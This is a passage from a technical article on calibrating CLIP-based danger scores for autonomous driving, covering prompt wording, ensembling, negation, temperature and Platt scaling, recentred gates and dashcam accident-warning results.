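| "there are ... objects" | 81.1% | 9.3% | 0.543 |
| "the nearest shape in this image is ..." | 80.1% | 10.8% | 0.461 |

ECE rises at every step as the angles shrink. But accuracy also falls, and across these five prompts accuracy predicts ECE almost as well as the angles do (correlations of −0.98 and −0.99). The larger comparison in *C-TPT* is better evidence, though its 3-point accuracy band is about as wide as the range of accuracies in this table.

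The wording should have some effect, because the log-odds between two labels shrink as their text vectors get closer together. A template that moves every text vector halfway towards their average has the same effect as doubling τ. A long phrase shared by all labels could plausibly have a similar effect, because most of the sentence is then the same for every label.

If this explanation is right, spread should improve calibration only where CLIP is underconfident, as it is on Caltech101, at least with ViT-B/16. The same change of wording should worsen calibration on datasets where CLIP is overconfident.

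Both papers nevertheless treat spread as generally good. They link crowded text vectors to the overconfidence caused by TPT, which tunes a prompt for each test image. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. In the one TPT example that Ahamed and colleagues list beside its untuned version, tuning "a toy ..." increased the angular distance from 0.600 to 0.622. Rewarding spread during tuning did reduce TPT's average ECE from 11.6% to 5.1% for ViT-B/16, but the untuned prompt's average was lower, at 4.4%.

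A danger score based on one safe prompt and one danger prompt uses only two text vectors, so the spread is half the distance between them. Suppose their cosine is 0.9 and a frame gets a danger score of 0.88. Rewording the prompts so that the cosine falls to 0.7 puts the vectors 1.7 times as far apart. If the image vector keeps the same angle to the line between them, the log-odds grow by the same factor and the score rises to 0.97.

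### Ways to combine several wordings

People often use a prompt ensemble, which combines several wordings of a label into one score. That score depends on what they combine.

In this example, a frame has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.22 with four danger prompts, and 0.25 with each of four safe prompts. The temperature is 0.01.

Averaging the similarities gives 0.24 for danger and 0.25 for safety, and a softmax over these two numbers puts danger at 27%. Tetteh and Fleming's prompt margin combines its prompts this way.

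Another method is to average probabilities instead, by pairing each danger prompt with a safe prompt and running a softmax on each pair. The four danger probabilities are 95%, 27%, 5% and 5%, and their mean is 33%.

Radford and colleagues averaged the text vectors, which CLIP then uses as if they came from a single prompt. The usual procedure scales the average back to length 1, and this step matters more than it seems to. If *K* text vectors have a mean pairwise cosine of ρ, their average has length

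$$\ell=\sqrt{\frac1K+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\rho}$$

Scaling the averaged prompt embedding back to length 1 divides the mean similarity by ℓ, the embedding's length before scaling. If the danger prompts have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.8 and the safe prompts 0.9, these lengths are 0.922 and 0.962. The similarities become 0.2603 and 0.2599, and danger gets 51%. Without the rescaling, danger would get 27%, the same as when the similarities are averaged.

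| Method | Danger score |
|---|---|
| Average the similarities | 27% |
| Average the probabilities | 33% |
| Average the text vectors and rescale | 51% |
| Pool the softmax shares of all eight prompts | 84% |

The rescaling favours whichever group has more varied sentences. This matters little in object recognition, where every label goes into the same templates, so the groups should be about equally varied. But danger and safe prompts are separate sets of sentences, and there are probably more ways to describe an accident than an uneventful drive.

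Averaging makes sense for paraphrases, which describe the same thing, but danger prompts often describe different things. A car driving the wrong way down an empty road is in danger, but it looks nothing like a car hitting a barrier. When the scores are averaged, the prompts that don't fit the image pull down the score from the one that does. Pooling avoids this because a single good match is enough, but it makes the score depend on the number of prompts.

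### What ensembles improve

The argument for prompt ensembles is that they improve accuracy. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ViT-B/16 model classifies 64.2% of ImageNet images correctly with bare label names, 66.9% with "A photo of ..." and 68.6% with the 80 templates from the original CLIP work by Radford and colleagues. Radford and colleagues also wrote separate sets of templates for other datasets, such as "i love my ...!" for cars. Writing such sets takes work and usually requires labelled images to test them on.

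Allingham and colleagues wanted to choose templates without labelled images. They pooled 247 templates and first rated a template as suitable if a typical image had a high similarity to its best-matching label when that label was placed in the template. On ImageNet, this rule gave the highest score to "a example of a person practicing ...", which makes no sense for most of the labels.

They suggest two causes. Words that are common in the training captions, such as "person", tend to get high similarities with any image. And many test images contain people even though the labels are about something else. To correct for both, they subtract each prompt's average similarity to 20,000 random web images and to the test images, giving the two averages equal weight. The score of template *p* is then

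$$s_p=\operatorname*{mean}_{\mathbf v}\;\max_c\Big[\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf t_{p,c})-\tfrac12\big(E^{\text{web}}_{p,c}+E^{\text{test}}_{p,c}\big)\Big]$$

where *c* runs over the labels. A softmax over these scores gives the weight of each template in the ensemble.

For ViT-B/16, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 66.1% with equal weights for all templates, 67.4% with the new weights and 67.3% with the hand-written sets. A variant that discards low-scoring templates reached 67.7%, but Allingham and colleagues chose its cut-off using accuracy across the datasets, which requires labels.

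The frequency bias is a bigger problem for danger scores than for object labels. A template with the word "person" raises the similarity scores for both cats and dogs, so most of the bias cancels in the softmax. It may not cancel when the safe and danger prompts are different sentences. In Tetteh and Fleming's race track prompts, "racecar" appears in three of the four safe prompts and two of the four danger prompts. If that word raises CLIP's similarity scores in every frame of a racing simulator, it favors the safe side whether or not the frame shows danger.

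Tetteh and Fleming attribute the positive margins on their frames to how CLIP responds to these sets of prompts rather than to what the frames show. At τ = 0.01, an offset of 0.02 multiplies the odds of "safe" by 7.4.

Subtracting each prompt's average similarity over driving frames would remove the offset, but it would also put an average frame's danger score near 50%, as DRC's correction does. Allingham and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the subtraction only to choose weights, and classify with the original similarities.

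None of these gains are evidence of better calibration. Yoon and colleagues give the most direct test, in which they averaged the similarities of four nearly identical templates ("a photo of a", "a photo of the", "a picture of a" and "a picture of the") and compared the result with "a photo of a" alone:

| Model and test sets | Accuracy: one template | Four | ECE: one template | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
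| ResNet-50, 11 datasets | 55.9% | 57.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| ViT-B/16, 11 datasets | 63.7% | 64.2% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50, shifted ImageNet sets | 40.6% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| ViT-B/16, shifted ImageNet sets | 57.2% | 58.4% | 5.0% | 6.1% |

Accuracy rose in every row, while ECE stayed the same or got worse. ResNet-50's overall ECE stayed at 5.6%, but it rose on 8 of the 11 datasets, and a drop from 15.4% to 7.7% on satellite images offset much of the increase. ECE may have risen because averaging shrinks the gaps between labels wherever the wordings disagree, so confidence falls while accuracy rises. That would make ECE worse on datasets where CLIP's confidence was already too low. This can't fully explain the results, because ECE on textures halved for one model and rose by more than half for the other.

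### Counting prompts

Even adding paraphrases of existing prompts can change a pooled score. Suppose a system has four prompts each for accidents, low-risk situations and safe driving, and a frame is equally similar to all twelve. Each prompt gets a twelfth of the probability, so the four accident prompts add up to a danger score of 4/12, or 0.33. If someone adds four paraphrases of the accident prompts, and the frame is equally similar to those too, the score rises to 8/16, or 0.50, even though the frame contains no more evidence of an accident.

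In general, pooling multiplies the odds of danger by the number of danger prompts and divides them by the number of safe ones. At τ = 0.01, doubling the number of danger prompts has the same effect as raising every danger cosine by 0.007, which is about half the standard deviation of the danger cosines on Tetteh and Fleming's race track. When the score is low, doubling the danger prompts nearly doubles it, for example from 1% to 2%. This could easily push a frame over a low stopping threshold.

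Dividing each group's total by its number of prompts fixes the case where all prompts match equally well, but not the case where one hazard has more paraphrases than the others. In the frame with danger cosines of 0.28, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.22, adding three paraphrases of the best-matching prompt, each also at 0.28, would raise the average danger similarity from 0.240 to 0.257 and the danger score computed from averaged similarities from 27% to 67%. The list of prompts therefore works like a set of prior beliefs about which hazards are likely, even if unintentionally.

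### "Safe" and "not safe"

CLIP handles negation badly, so adding "not" to a prompt doesn't reliably produce its opposite. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical scans. Its tasks include finding pictures that contain one thing but not another, and choosing the right caption when some of the captions contain negations. CLIP-type models often performed at about chance level. Training CLIP further on millions of synthetic captions with negations improved its multiple-choice accuracy by 28%, so the weakness seems to come at least partly from training on web captions, which rarely mention what a picture doesn't show.

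If CLIP largely ignores "not", then "the car is safe" and "the car is not safe" have almost the same similarity to every frame. A danger score built from them would stay near 0.5 or, worse, depend on accidental differences between the two sentences. At τ = 0.01, a similarity difference of just 0.01 gives a score of 0.73.

Other prompts contain negation that is easier to miss. One of Tetteh and Fleming's safe prompts is "the car is driving efficiently without collisions", and the positive goal in *VLM-RL* is "the road is clear with no car accidents". A model that ignores "without" and "no" would treat these as descriptions of collisions and accidents. Suppose a crash then raised the similarity of every prompt that mentions a crash or collision by 0.03. Two of the four danger prompts do, so the danger average would rise by 0.015. One of the four safe prompts does too, so the safe average would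 rise by 0.0075 and cancel half of the change in the margin. *VLM-RL* has only one sentence on each side, so its positive prompt could cancel the whole change. The effect in those systems is probably smaller, since "clear" and "efficiently" also affect the similarity. But when Tetteh and Fleming later negated all four of their safe prompts, the new scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the originals within episodes.

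Training can teach a model to handle "no". In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues added a second text encoder to CLIP to help it recognise pictures that show none of the known objects. They gave the encoder learned "no" prompts and trained it on captioned images to match pictures that lack what a caption describes. Each label then has a "yes" vector and a "no" vector, and the model uses a softmax between them to estimate whether the label applies.

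This could help with a prompt like "no other cars", which describes a missing object. Whether it would help with "not safe" is less clear, because that is a judgement about what may happen next. With a frozen CLIP model, it is more practical to have both prompts describe something visible, for example "an empty road" instead of "a road with no accidents".

### Changing the prompts and retraining

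In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether changing the wording also changes a driving policy trained on the scores. They used three versions of their prompts: their standard list, one that added two danger prompts about stalling at low speed, and one that replaced "barrier" with "obstacle". The catastrophe rate, which is the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget, changed by at most 5 percentage points between versions. This held in the easy and hard settings of MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, and in a simpler task where a car has to reach a goal among hazards. They concluded that the method doesn't depend on one particular phrasing.

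A five-point difference may not be small, since in the simpler task the policy trained with CLIP had a catastrophe rate only 2.5 points lower than the one trained without it. On MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming later found that two sets of training runs with the same effective configuration differed by 7.5 points in the easy setting and 8.2 in the hard one. Wording would therefore need to have a fairly large effect to be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs.

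The test also changed only the danger prompts, which have little influence on the policy. They affect the multiplier update, but only negligibly, and the prompt margin, which sets the confidence gate. On MetaDrive, that gate was already close to fully open, with medians between 0.86 and 0.98 in the settings sampled. The safe prompts, whose similarity makes up the reward bonus, stayed the same.

A worked example shows how the outcome of training can be stable while the probability isn't. Take a frame with a margin of 0.04, and suppose that new wording raises its average similarity to the danger prompts by 0.01:

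| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt margin | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Danger score from a two-way softmax | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Confidence gate | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Reward bonus per step | 0.061 | 0.057 |

The danger score is now 2.6 times as high, but the policy's bonus has changed by only 6%. If the same shift applied to every frame, it would hardly affect which actions earn the most reward, but a rule that stopped the car at a 3% risk would behave very differently.

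Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of prompts per group on the race track, with one training run for each number. The return was 42.1 with one prompt per group, 48.4 with four and 48.9 with eight. They chose four because the gains levelled off.

However, these returns include the CLIP bonus. Tetteh and Fleming later found that the bonus made up more than 99% of the logged return in nine runs on the same level without the gate. The share should be nearly as high with the gate, since policies trained without CLIP earned a return of only about 1.

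The bonus at each step is 0.1 times the gate times the safety score, and the return adds it up over 1,000 steps. A return of 42.1 therefore means that the product of gate and safety score averaged about 0.42, and a return of 48.4 means it averaged about 0.48. Going from one prompt to four probably raised CLIP's output by about 15%, which raised the return because the return consists almost entirely of that output. Some of the increase may also come from the policy visiting different parts of the track.

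## Can temperature scaling or another correction repair the score?

A user with labelled frames can correct CLIP's danger scores by comparing them with what happened and fitting a formula that maps each score to a better probability. The most common formula for CLIP is temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number. It works well for recognising objects, but it isn't enough for a choice between "safe" and "about to crash".

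### Fitting one temperature

Temperature scaling divides CLIP's scaled similarities by a number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)},\qquad z_k=\frac{\cos(\text{image},\text{text}_k)}{0.01}$$

Temperature scaling amounts to replacing CLIP's τ of 0.01 with 0.01*T*. The probabilities become less extreme when *T* is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1.

Engineers choose *T* by running the frozen model on labelled images and finding the value that minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. −log *p* is 0.13 when *p* is 0.88 and 2.12 when *p* is 0.12, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. If the model chooses between two labels on ten images, and the favoured label always leads by a cosine difference of 0.02, CLIP gives that label a probability of 88% each time. If the favoured label is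 correct on only eight of the ten images, the average is lowest when the stated probability is 80%, which requires a *T* of 1.44.

Like any change of τ, this method keeps the labels in the same order, so the top label stays the same. It therefore can't reduce accuracy or correct a wrong answer.

Danger scores that pool several prompts are an exception, because a new temperature can change their decisions. Say one danger prompt has a cosine of 0.28 and three safe prompts have 0.27 each. The danger prompt gets 48% of the probability at τ = 0.01 and 71% at τ = 0.005. It has the highest share both times, but the pooled answer changes from "safe" to "dangerous". Anyone who fits a new temperature to a pooled score therefore has to measure accuracy again.

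### Temperatures fitted on other images

Fitting a temperature on the task's own labelled images defeats the purpose of a zero-shot model. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Will LeVine and colleagues tried to get around this by fitting one temperature per CLIP model on ImageNet, with the prompt "a photo of a ...", and reusing it everywhere else. They tested it on three other datasets, which had 10, 100 and 397 labels. These are some of the average calibration errors (ECE):

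| Model and training data | As released | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

A temperature fitted on other data improved calibration for all nine models tested, but always less than one fitted on the task itself. Each model's best temperature, *T*, was nearly the same across datasets and prompts, at about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another.

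Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, extended this to 35 models, including SigLIP and other relatives of CLIP. After temperature scaling, their average ECE fell to about 5%, while that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers rose to about 15%. Temperature scaling also helped when the fitting data differed from the test data. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, lowered the calibration error on ImageNet's sketches and artworks. Temperatures fitted on coarser or finer labels than those in the test, such as "bag" instead of "backpack", also lowered the error.

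Tu and colleagues drew calibration images for temperature scaling at random, repeated this ten times, and found that the error levelled off after 40 to 50 images. ImageNet has far more labels than that, so most of them didn't appear in the calibration set. It makes sense that so few images were enough, because temperature scaling fits only one number, and an image of anything carries some information about whether the model is too confident.

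These results don't carry over to danger. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 50 frames has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous frame. If every frame in the sample is safe and CLIP scores the safe prompts higher on all of them, lowering the temperature always improves the fit, and the predicted probability of danger approaches zero for every frame in the sample.

A temperature borrowed from ImageNet could move the score in the wrong direction. On the most crowded level of Tetteh and Fleming's race track, the median frame without contact had a prompt margin of 0.0195. A two-prompt softmax turns that into a danger score of 12%, and dividing by a *T* of 1.55 raises it to 22%. The ImageNet temperature makes CLIP's predictions less confident, but only about 1.1% of the frames in that sample involved contact, so its predictions of no danger should be more confident on this track.

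**Choosing a temperature without labels.** Liang and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2026, called CoTS. It is meant for TPT, the method that tunes CLIP's prompt on each test image and makes it overconfident. CoTS makes altered copies of the image, keeps those on which the tuned model is most certain, and finds the *T* at which the tuned model's confidence on them comes closest to the untuned model's:

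$$T^*=\arg\min_T\ \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\Big(\max_k p_k^{\text{tuned}}(x_i;T)-\max_k p_k^{\text{zero-shot}}(x_i)\Big)^2$$

Here Ω is the set of copies it keeps. Over 11 datasets, TPT had an average ECE of 11.3%. CoTS cut this to 4.3%, the same as untuned CLIP, without changing any predicted labels.

The match arises because the method copies untuned CLIP's confidence, including its errors. On Caltech101, where untuned CLIP is underconfident, TPT had an ECE of 4.4% and CoTS raised it to 6.1%. Matching the untuned model's confidence would not repair a danger score, because that confidence is what is in doubt.

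No label-free method can avoid this problem without an assumption of that kind. If dashcam footage from two cities looks the same to CLIP, frame for frame, but drivers in one city brake later and crash ten times as often, any procedure that uses only the footage must give both cities the same probabilities. Those probabilities can be correct for at most one city.

### A two-prompt score needs an intercept

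With one safe and one danger prompt, or with two averages, the softmax reduces to a straight line. If *m* is the prompt margin, the log-odds of danger are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-\frac{m}{\tau}$$

Changing the temperature changes the slope of this line, but the line still passes through zero. A frame with a margin of zero therefore gets a danger score of 50% at every temperature, regardless of how common danger is or how much the wording favours one side.

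The margin's zero point has no special meaning. The median margin was positive in all 12 settings that Tetteh and Fleming sampled, and this offset varied in a way that no temperature could fix. On the race track, the median margin was 0.011 on the level without barriers, 0.018 on the next level and 0.025 on the most crowded one. Larger margins mean greater similarity to the safe prompts, so at CLIP's own temperature the median danger score would be 25% on the level without barriers and 8% on the most crowded one. The first paper took the steady rise as a sign that the margin tracks difficulty, but the more crowded levels scored as safer. Each level had only one video, so the trend may also be an accident of what those three videos showed.

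Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds the missing term. It fits a slope *a* and an intercept *b* on labelled frames:

$$p=\sigma(a\,m+b)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with *b* fixed at 0. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of frames at three margins. The temperature column uses the value that gives the lowest loss, τ = 0.0035:

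| Prompt margin | True share dangerous | Best temperature | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 5.3% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.33% |

The temperature controls both the level of the scores and the slope of the line. Bringing the scores down to around 1% requires a small temperature, which makes the line too steep, so the score is too high at low margins and close to zero at high ones. Platt scaling uses separate parameters, with *b* = −2.36 for the level and *a* = −112 for the slope.

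Temperature scaling does this well here only because the margins happen to be positive. If rewording the prompts lowered every margin by 0.03, to −0.02, −0.01 and 0, any temperature would give every frame a danger score of at least 50%. The best choice would be an infinite temperature, which gives every frame 50%. With Platt scaling, changing *b* to −5.72 would keep the probabilities the same as before.

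The conditions for the best fit explain the difference. At the best temperature, the errors (outcome minus stated probability), each multiplied by the frame's margin, add up to zero. With an intercept, the errors themselves also add up to zero, so the average stated probability equals the share of dangerous frames in the labelled data. A budget on expected cost needs this property. If only the base rate later changes, the prior correction described earlier changes just *b*.

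Apart from notation, the formula is the same as the sigmoid in Tetteh and Fleming's confidence gate, and their first paper cites Platt for it. But Platt scaling means fitting *a* and *b* to outcomes, which is what makes it useful, and Tetteh and Fleming set their parameters from unlabelled margins.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability of danger never falls as the danger score rises, rather than that the relationship follows a straight line. The procedure sorts the labelled frames by score and starts with each frame as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher share of dangerous frames than the group after it, the two merge and take their combined share. If four equally large groups have shares of 1%, 3%, 2% and 8%, the middle two merge at 2.5%, so the fitted probabilities are 1%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 8%. In an appendix, LeVine and colleagues report that isotonic regression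 considerably reduces CLIP's miscalibration.

This flexibility is a drawback when danger is rare. If the highest-scoring frame in the labelled data happens to be dangerous, that one frame is enough to set the top step of the staircase to 100%. Platt scaling is less likely to do this because every frame influences the same two numbers. If danger becomes less common as the score rises, the best-fitting staircase that never steps down is flat, and every frame gets the base rate. That probability would be correct on average, but the score would no longer help distinguish dangerous frames from safe ones.

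### How many labels that takes

A reasonable target is 200 dangerous frames, which requires labeling about 20,000 frames at a base rate of 1%. The random error in a count of *n* rare events is about √*n*, so 200 dangerous frames give the overall rate with a relative error of about 7%. If they are spread evenly over five score ranges, each range has 40, and the relative error in its rate is about 16%.

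These figures depend on the frames being independent, but video frames aren't. The race-track simulator runs at 25 frames per second, so 20,000 consecutive frames cover just over 13 minutes of driving, and 200 dangerous frames cover 8 seconds. Those 200 frames could all come from four crashes, each with a two-second approach. The rate would then be based on four events, with an error of about 50%.

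Collecting 200 separate two-second dangers would take about 11 hours of driving, or 20,000 labels at one frame every two seconds. Tetteh and Fleming had 25,000 frames per level, including 269 contact frames on the crowded level, but these came from only 25 episodes and five policies. Anyone who fits a correction on such data should also test it on whole episodes left out of the fit, because neighbouring frames split between the fitting and test sets are almost the same example.

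Choosing frames deliberately reduces the number of labels needed. For example, one can take 200 frames from just before logged collisions and add 200 ordinary frames. In a logistic model, this selection changes the intercept *b* but not the slope. If half of the labelled frames are dangerous and the true rate is 1%, the correction is to subtract log 99, or about 4.6, from *b*. The true rate has to come from another source, such as a count of crashes, which takes much less work than labelling every frame.

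In a simulator, labeling takes almost no effort because the program records every contact. But anyone with enough recorded contacts to calibrate CLIP's danger score could also use them to train a collision predictor on the simulator's own measurements of speed and distance, which weakens the case for using CLIP there. With real video, someone has to watch the footage to label it. In both cases, the correction goes out of date when the policy changes, because the base rate changes with it.

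### Recentring the gate without labels

Tetteh and Fleming tried to correct for the margin offset without labels by adjusting their confidence gate, κ = |2σ(*s*(*m* − *c*)) − 1|. At the default settings (*s* = 100 and *c* = 0), positive margins had pushed the gate's median value on MetaDrive to between 0.86 and 0.98. At the hardest level, the gate's value was above 0.9 on 93% of the sampled frames. This is called saturation, which means the gate is nearly always open and barely distinguishes one frame from another.

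Their remedy takes 500 frames from a randomly acting driver, sets *c* to the median margin, and sets *s* from the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the margins that cut off the lowest and highest quarters:

$$c=\text{median},\qquad s=\frac{\log 3}{\text{IQR}}$$

The rule gives a frame at the median a gate value of 0 and a frame one interquartile range away a value of 0.5. Applying it to the MetaDrive frames lowered the median gate value to between 0.05 and 0.30.

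That fall follows from the rule's arithmetic. When numbers are spread symmetrically around their median, half of them lie within half an interquartile range of it, so the rule gives a median gate value of about 0.27, even if the numbers are random. The new values show that the gate now varies between frames, but they don't show that the variation is meaningful.

The first paper also reported that MetaDrive policies trained with the recentred gate differed little from the others, and attributed this to saturation. The later paper discloses that these runs had in fact used the original gate.

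Tetteh and Fleming checked whether the gate could pick out frames with contact. After recentring, its AUC rose from 0.13 to 0.82 on one level of the race track and from 0.34 to 0.78 on the most crowded level. Their first explanation was that the original gate performed near chance because it was saturated. They concluded that recentring had made it a meaningful danger predictor.

That explanation can't be right, because an AUC of 0.13 is far from chance. In a randomly chosen pair of one contact frame and one other frame, the contact frame has the lower gate value 87% of the time. Saturation doesn't produce this either, because the AUC depends only on which frame of each pair scores higher, and squeezing the values towards 1 keeps them in order. Any correction that always rises with the score also keeps the order, so Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change the AUC, and isotonic regression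 can change it only by creating ties.

So recentring must have changed the order of the frames, and the absolute value in the formula is the only part that can. With *c* = 0 and positive margins, the absolute value does nothing, and the gate simply rises with the margin. Once *c* lies in the middle of the margins, it folds the lower half up over the upper half. The values fitted to the less crowded level, *s* = 143 and *c* = 0.0223, show the effect:

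| Frame | Margin | Original gate | Recentred gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median frame with contact | 0.0115 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Median frame without contact | 0.0225 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Frame equally far on the safe side | 0.0331 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Contact frames on this level have unusually low margins, all below *c*, so the original gate ranked them low and the folded gate ranks them high. Tetteh and Fleming report in their later paper that negating the margin works better still on this level, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.82 for the recentred gate.

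The most crowded level is a little different, because the gate's AUC there is 0.78, while the negated margin's would be 0.66 if all the margins were positive there too. About 29% of the contact frames on that level lay above *c*, so folding probably helped by catching frames that were unusual in either direction. If so, the gate detects odd-looking frames, some of which involve contact. Even there, less than 13% of the frames it flagged at the reported thresholds were contact frames.

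Ranking contact frames high is also wrong for this gate, because the gate multiplies a reward. With a safety score of 0.62, the original gate gives the median contact frame a bonus of 0.032 and the median frame without contact 0.050. The recentred gate gives them 0.040 and 0.001. A better AUC for contact here means a larger bonus for frames with contact. The simulator's own cost of 1 per contact outweighs this bonus once the multiplier has grown, but the bonus still offsets part of that cost.

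The rule is also unstable. In the five training runs that used it, the estimates of *c* ranged from 0.014 to 0.029 and those of *s* from 109 to 562. The estimates of *c* varied by more than the gap between the median margins of contact frames and other frames on either level, so whether a typical contact frame counts as unusual could depend on which 500 frames the random driver produced.

Tetteh and Fleming withdrew the original interpretation in their later paper. They write that the rule "sets the gate scale without calibrating a probability" and that the high AUC doesn't establish a directional danger score.

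### Other ways to handle an unreliable score

Some methods give up on a single corrected probability, and others replace the score altogether. They offer different assurances:

| Method | Labels it needs | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Dangerous frames | Limits the share of dangers missed |
| Credal set | Safe and dangerous frames | Lists the probabilities the labels support |
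| Classifier on image vectors | Safe and dangerous frames, in larger numbers | None, but can improve the ranking |
| Score stated by a generative model | None | None |

**Conformal prediction** turns any score into a set of possible answers that contains the true one a chosen percentage of the time. In its basic form, it doesn't guarantee that rare dangers will be detected. If 1% of frames are dangerous, a system that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time, so it satisfies a 99% guarantee while missing every dangerous frame.

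A version that treats dangerous frames separately is more useful. If 199 labelled dangerous frames are sorted by danger score, the score of a new dangerous frame is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 gaps below, between and above them. An alarm that goes off at or above the tenth-lowest score therefore misses a new dangerous frame at most 10 times in 200, or 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated or pure noise, but a noisy score causes many false alarms. With an AUC of 0.5, the alarm would typically have to go off on about 95% of all frames to catch 95% of the dangerous ones. The guarantee also requires new dangerous frames to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if they had all been drawn from the same pool in random order. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because the policy learns to avoid some dangers and runs into others.

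**Credal sets** are sets of probabilities that all remain plausible given the data. *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) builds them from a single trained model, which makes the method practical for models as large as CLIP. The researchers add a number *t* to one label's score on every labelled example and find how far *t* can move, up or down, before the likelihood of the labels falls below a chosen fraction of its maximum. The probabilities at the two extremes are the limits of an interval.

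With only two labels, *t* is the intercept from Platt scaling, so the interval shows how precisely the labelled frames determine it. Suppose a model gives every frame a 1% chance of danger, and the chosen fraction is 15%. If 2 of 200 labelled frames are dangerous, the interval runs from about 0.2% to 3%; if 200 of 20,000 are dangerous, it runs from 0.9% to 1.1%. The calculation treats frames as independent, so the interval would be too narrow for video.

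The method assumes that the starting model already fits the labels as well as possible. A zero-shot danger score doesn't, so someone would first have to fit an intercept. Hofman and colleagues also shift only the label's overall level, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the score ranks the frames badly.

**A small classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors** can improve the ranking. The prompt margin is the image vector multiplied by a fixed direction, namely the average safe text vector minus the average danger text vector. Platt scaling stretches and shifts the result but keeps that direction. Logistic regression on the whole image vector learns a direction from the labels instead:

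$$p=\sigma(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v+b)$$

If the vector contains visual signs of danger that the prompts miss, the classifier can learn to use them. But the vectors of the CLIP model on the race track have 512 numbers, so the classifier has 512 weights to learn. From 200 dangerous frames of a handful of crashes, it could easily learn to recognise one particular corner instead of danger. The classifier can also be overconfident, so it would need its own calibration check. It also loses the main advantage of a zero-shot score, which is that you can add a new hazard just by writing a new sentence.

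Generative models can output a number directly. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model an image from the car's front camera and the car's speed. The instructions set an order for the reasoning and a scale from 1.0 ("ideal") down to 0.0–0.1 ("critical"), with values in between where appropriate. The model returns a short explanation and a safety score once for each state in a fixed set of driving data. A second model then learns to predict the score in imagined continuations of the drive.

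The speed is an advantage over a CLIP score, which depends only on a still frame. In *VLM-SAFE*, policy updates pursue reward more aggressively when the score is high and less so when it is low, while a separate cost constraint stays in force.

Qu and colleagues call the number a "safety probability" in one place and a score in another. "Score" is more accurate because the scale ties numbers to descriptions such as "critical", not to how often such situations end in a collision. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that one in five such states leads to an accident. Turning the score into a probability would again require labelled outcomes and something like Platt scaling.

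## Does a high danger score mean that the model sees a hazard?

Platt scaling and the other corrections can help only if the danger score changes with danger. Even if it does, the score may be responding to something other than the hazard. If accidents are more common at busy junctions, a score that was higher only because a junction was busy would have an AUC above 0.5, but it wouldn't change when a car in the junction started to swerve.

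### Accident warnings from dashcam videos

The most favourable evidence comes from real traffic. Avena and colleagues tested their pooled MobileCLIP score on the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD), whose test set has 165 five-second clips that end in an accident and 301 without one. They scored frames one at a time and also tried three ways of smoothing over neighbouring frames. Here are their results beside those of four methods that other researchers trained on labelled accident videos:

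| Method | Average precision | Mean warning time |
|---|---|---|
| DSA (trained) | 48.1% | 1.34 s |
| AdaLEA (trained) | 52.3% | 3.43 s |
| DSTA (trained) | 56.1% | 3.66 s |
| RARE (trained) | 62.2% | 2.51 s |
| MobileCLIP, single frames | 48.6% | 2.40 s |
| MobileCLIP, moving average of image vectors | 50.9% | 2.31 s |
| MobileCLIP, average of recent similarities | 49.7% | 2.52 s |
| MobileCLIP, weighted window of image vectors | 49.9% | 2.49 s |

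MobileCLIP matches DSA without any training on driving, which is impressive. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 35%, because 35% of the test clips contain an accident, and MobileCLIP scores 13 to 16 points higher. If the scores of clips with and without accidents followed bell curves of equal width, an average precision of 50% would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.65.

The warning times are less impressive than they look. The accident comes about 4.5 seconds into a clip, so an alarm that went off at a random moment before it would give 2.25 seconds of warning on average. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020) notes that false alarms can give a method very long warning times. In *BADAS* (2025), Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues report that DSTA had a mean warning time of 9.8 seconds on another set of dashcam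 videos, but an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

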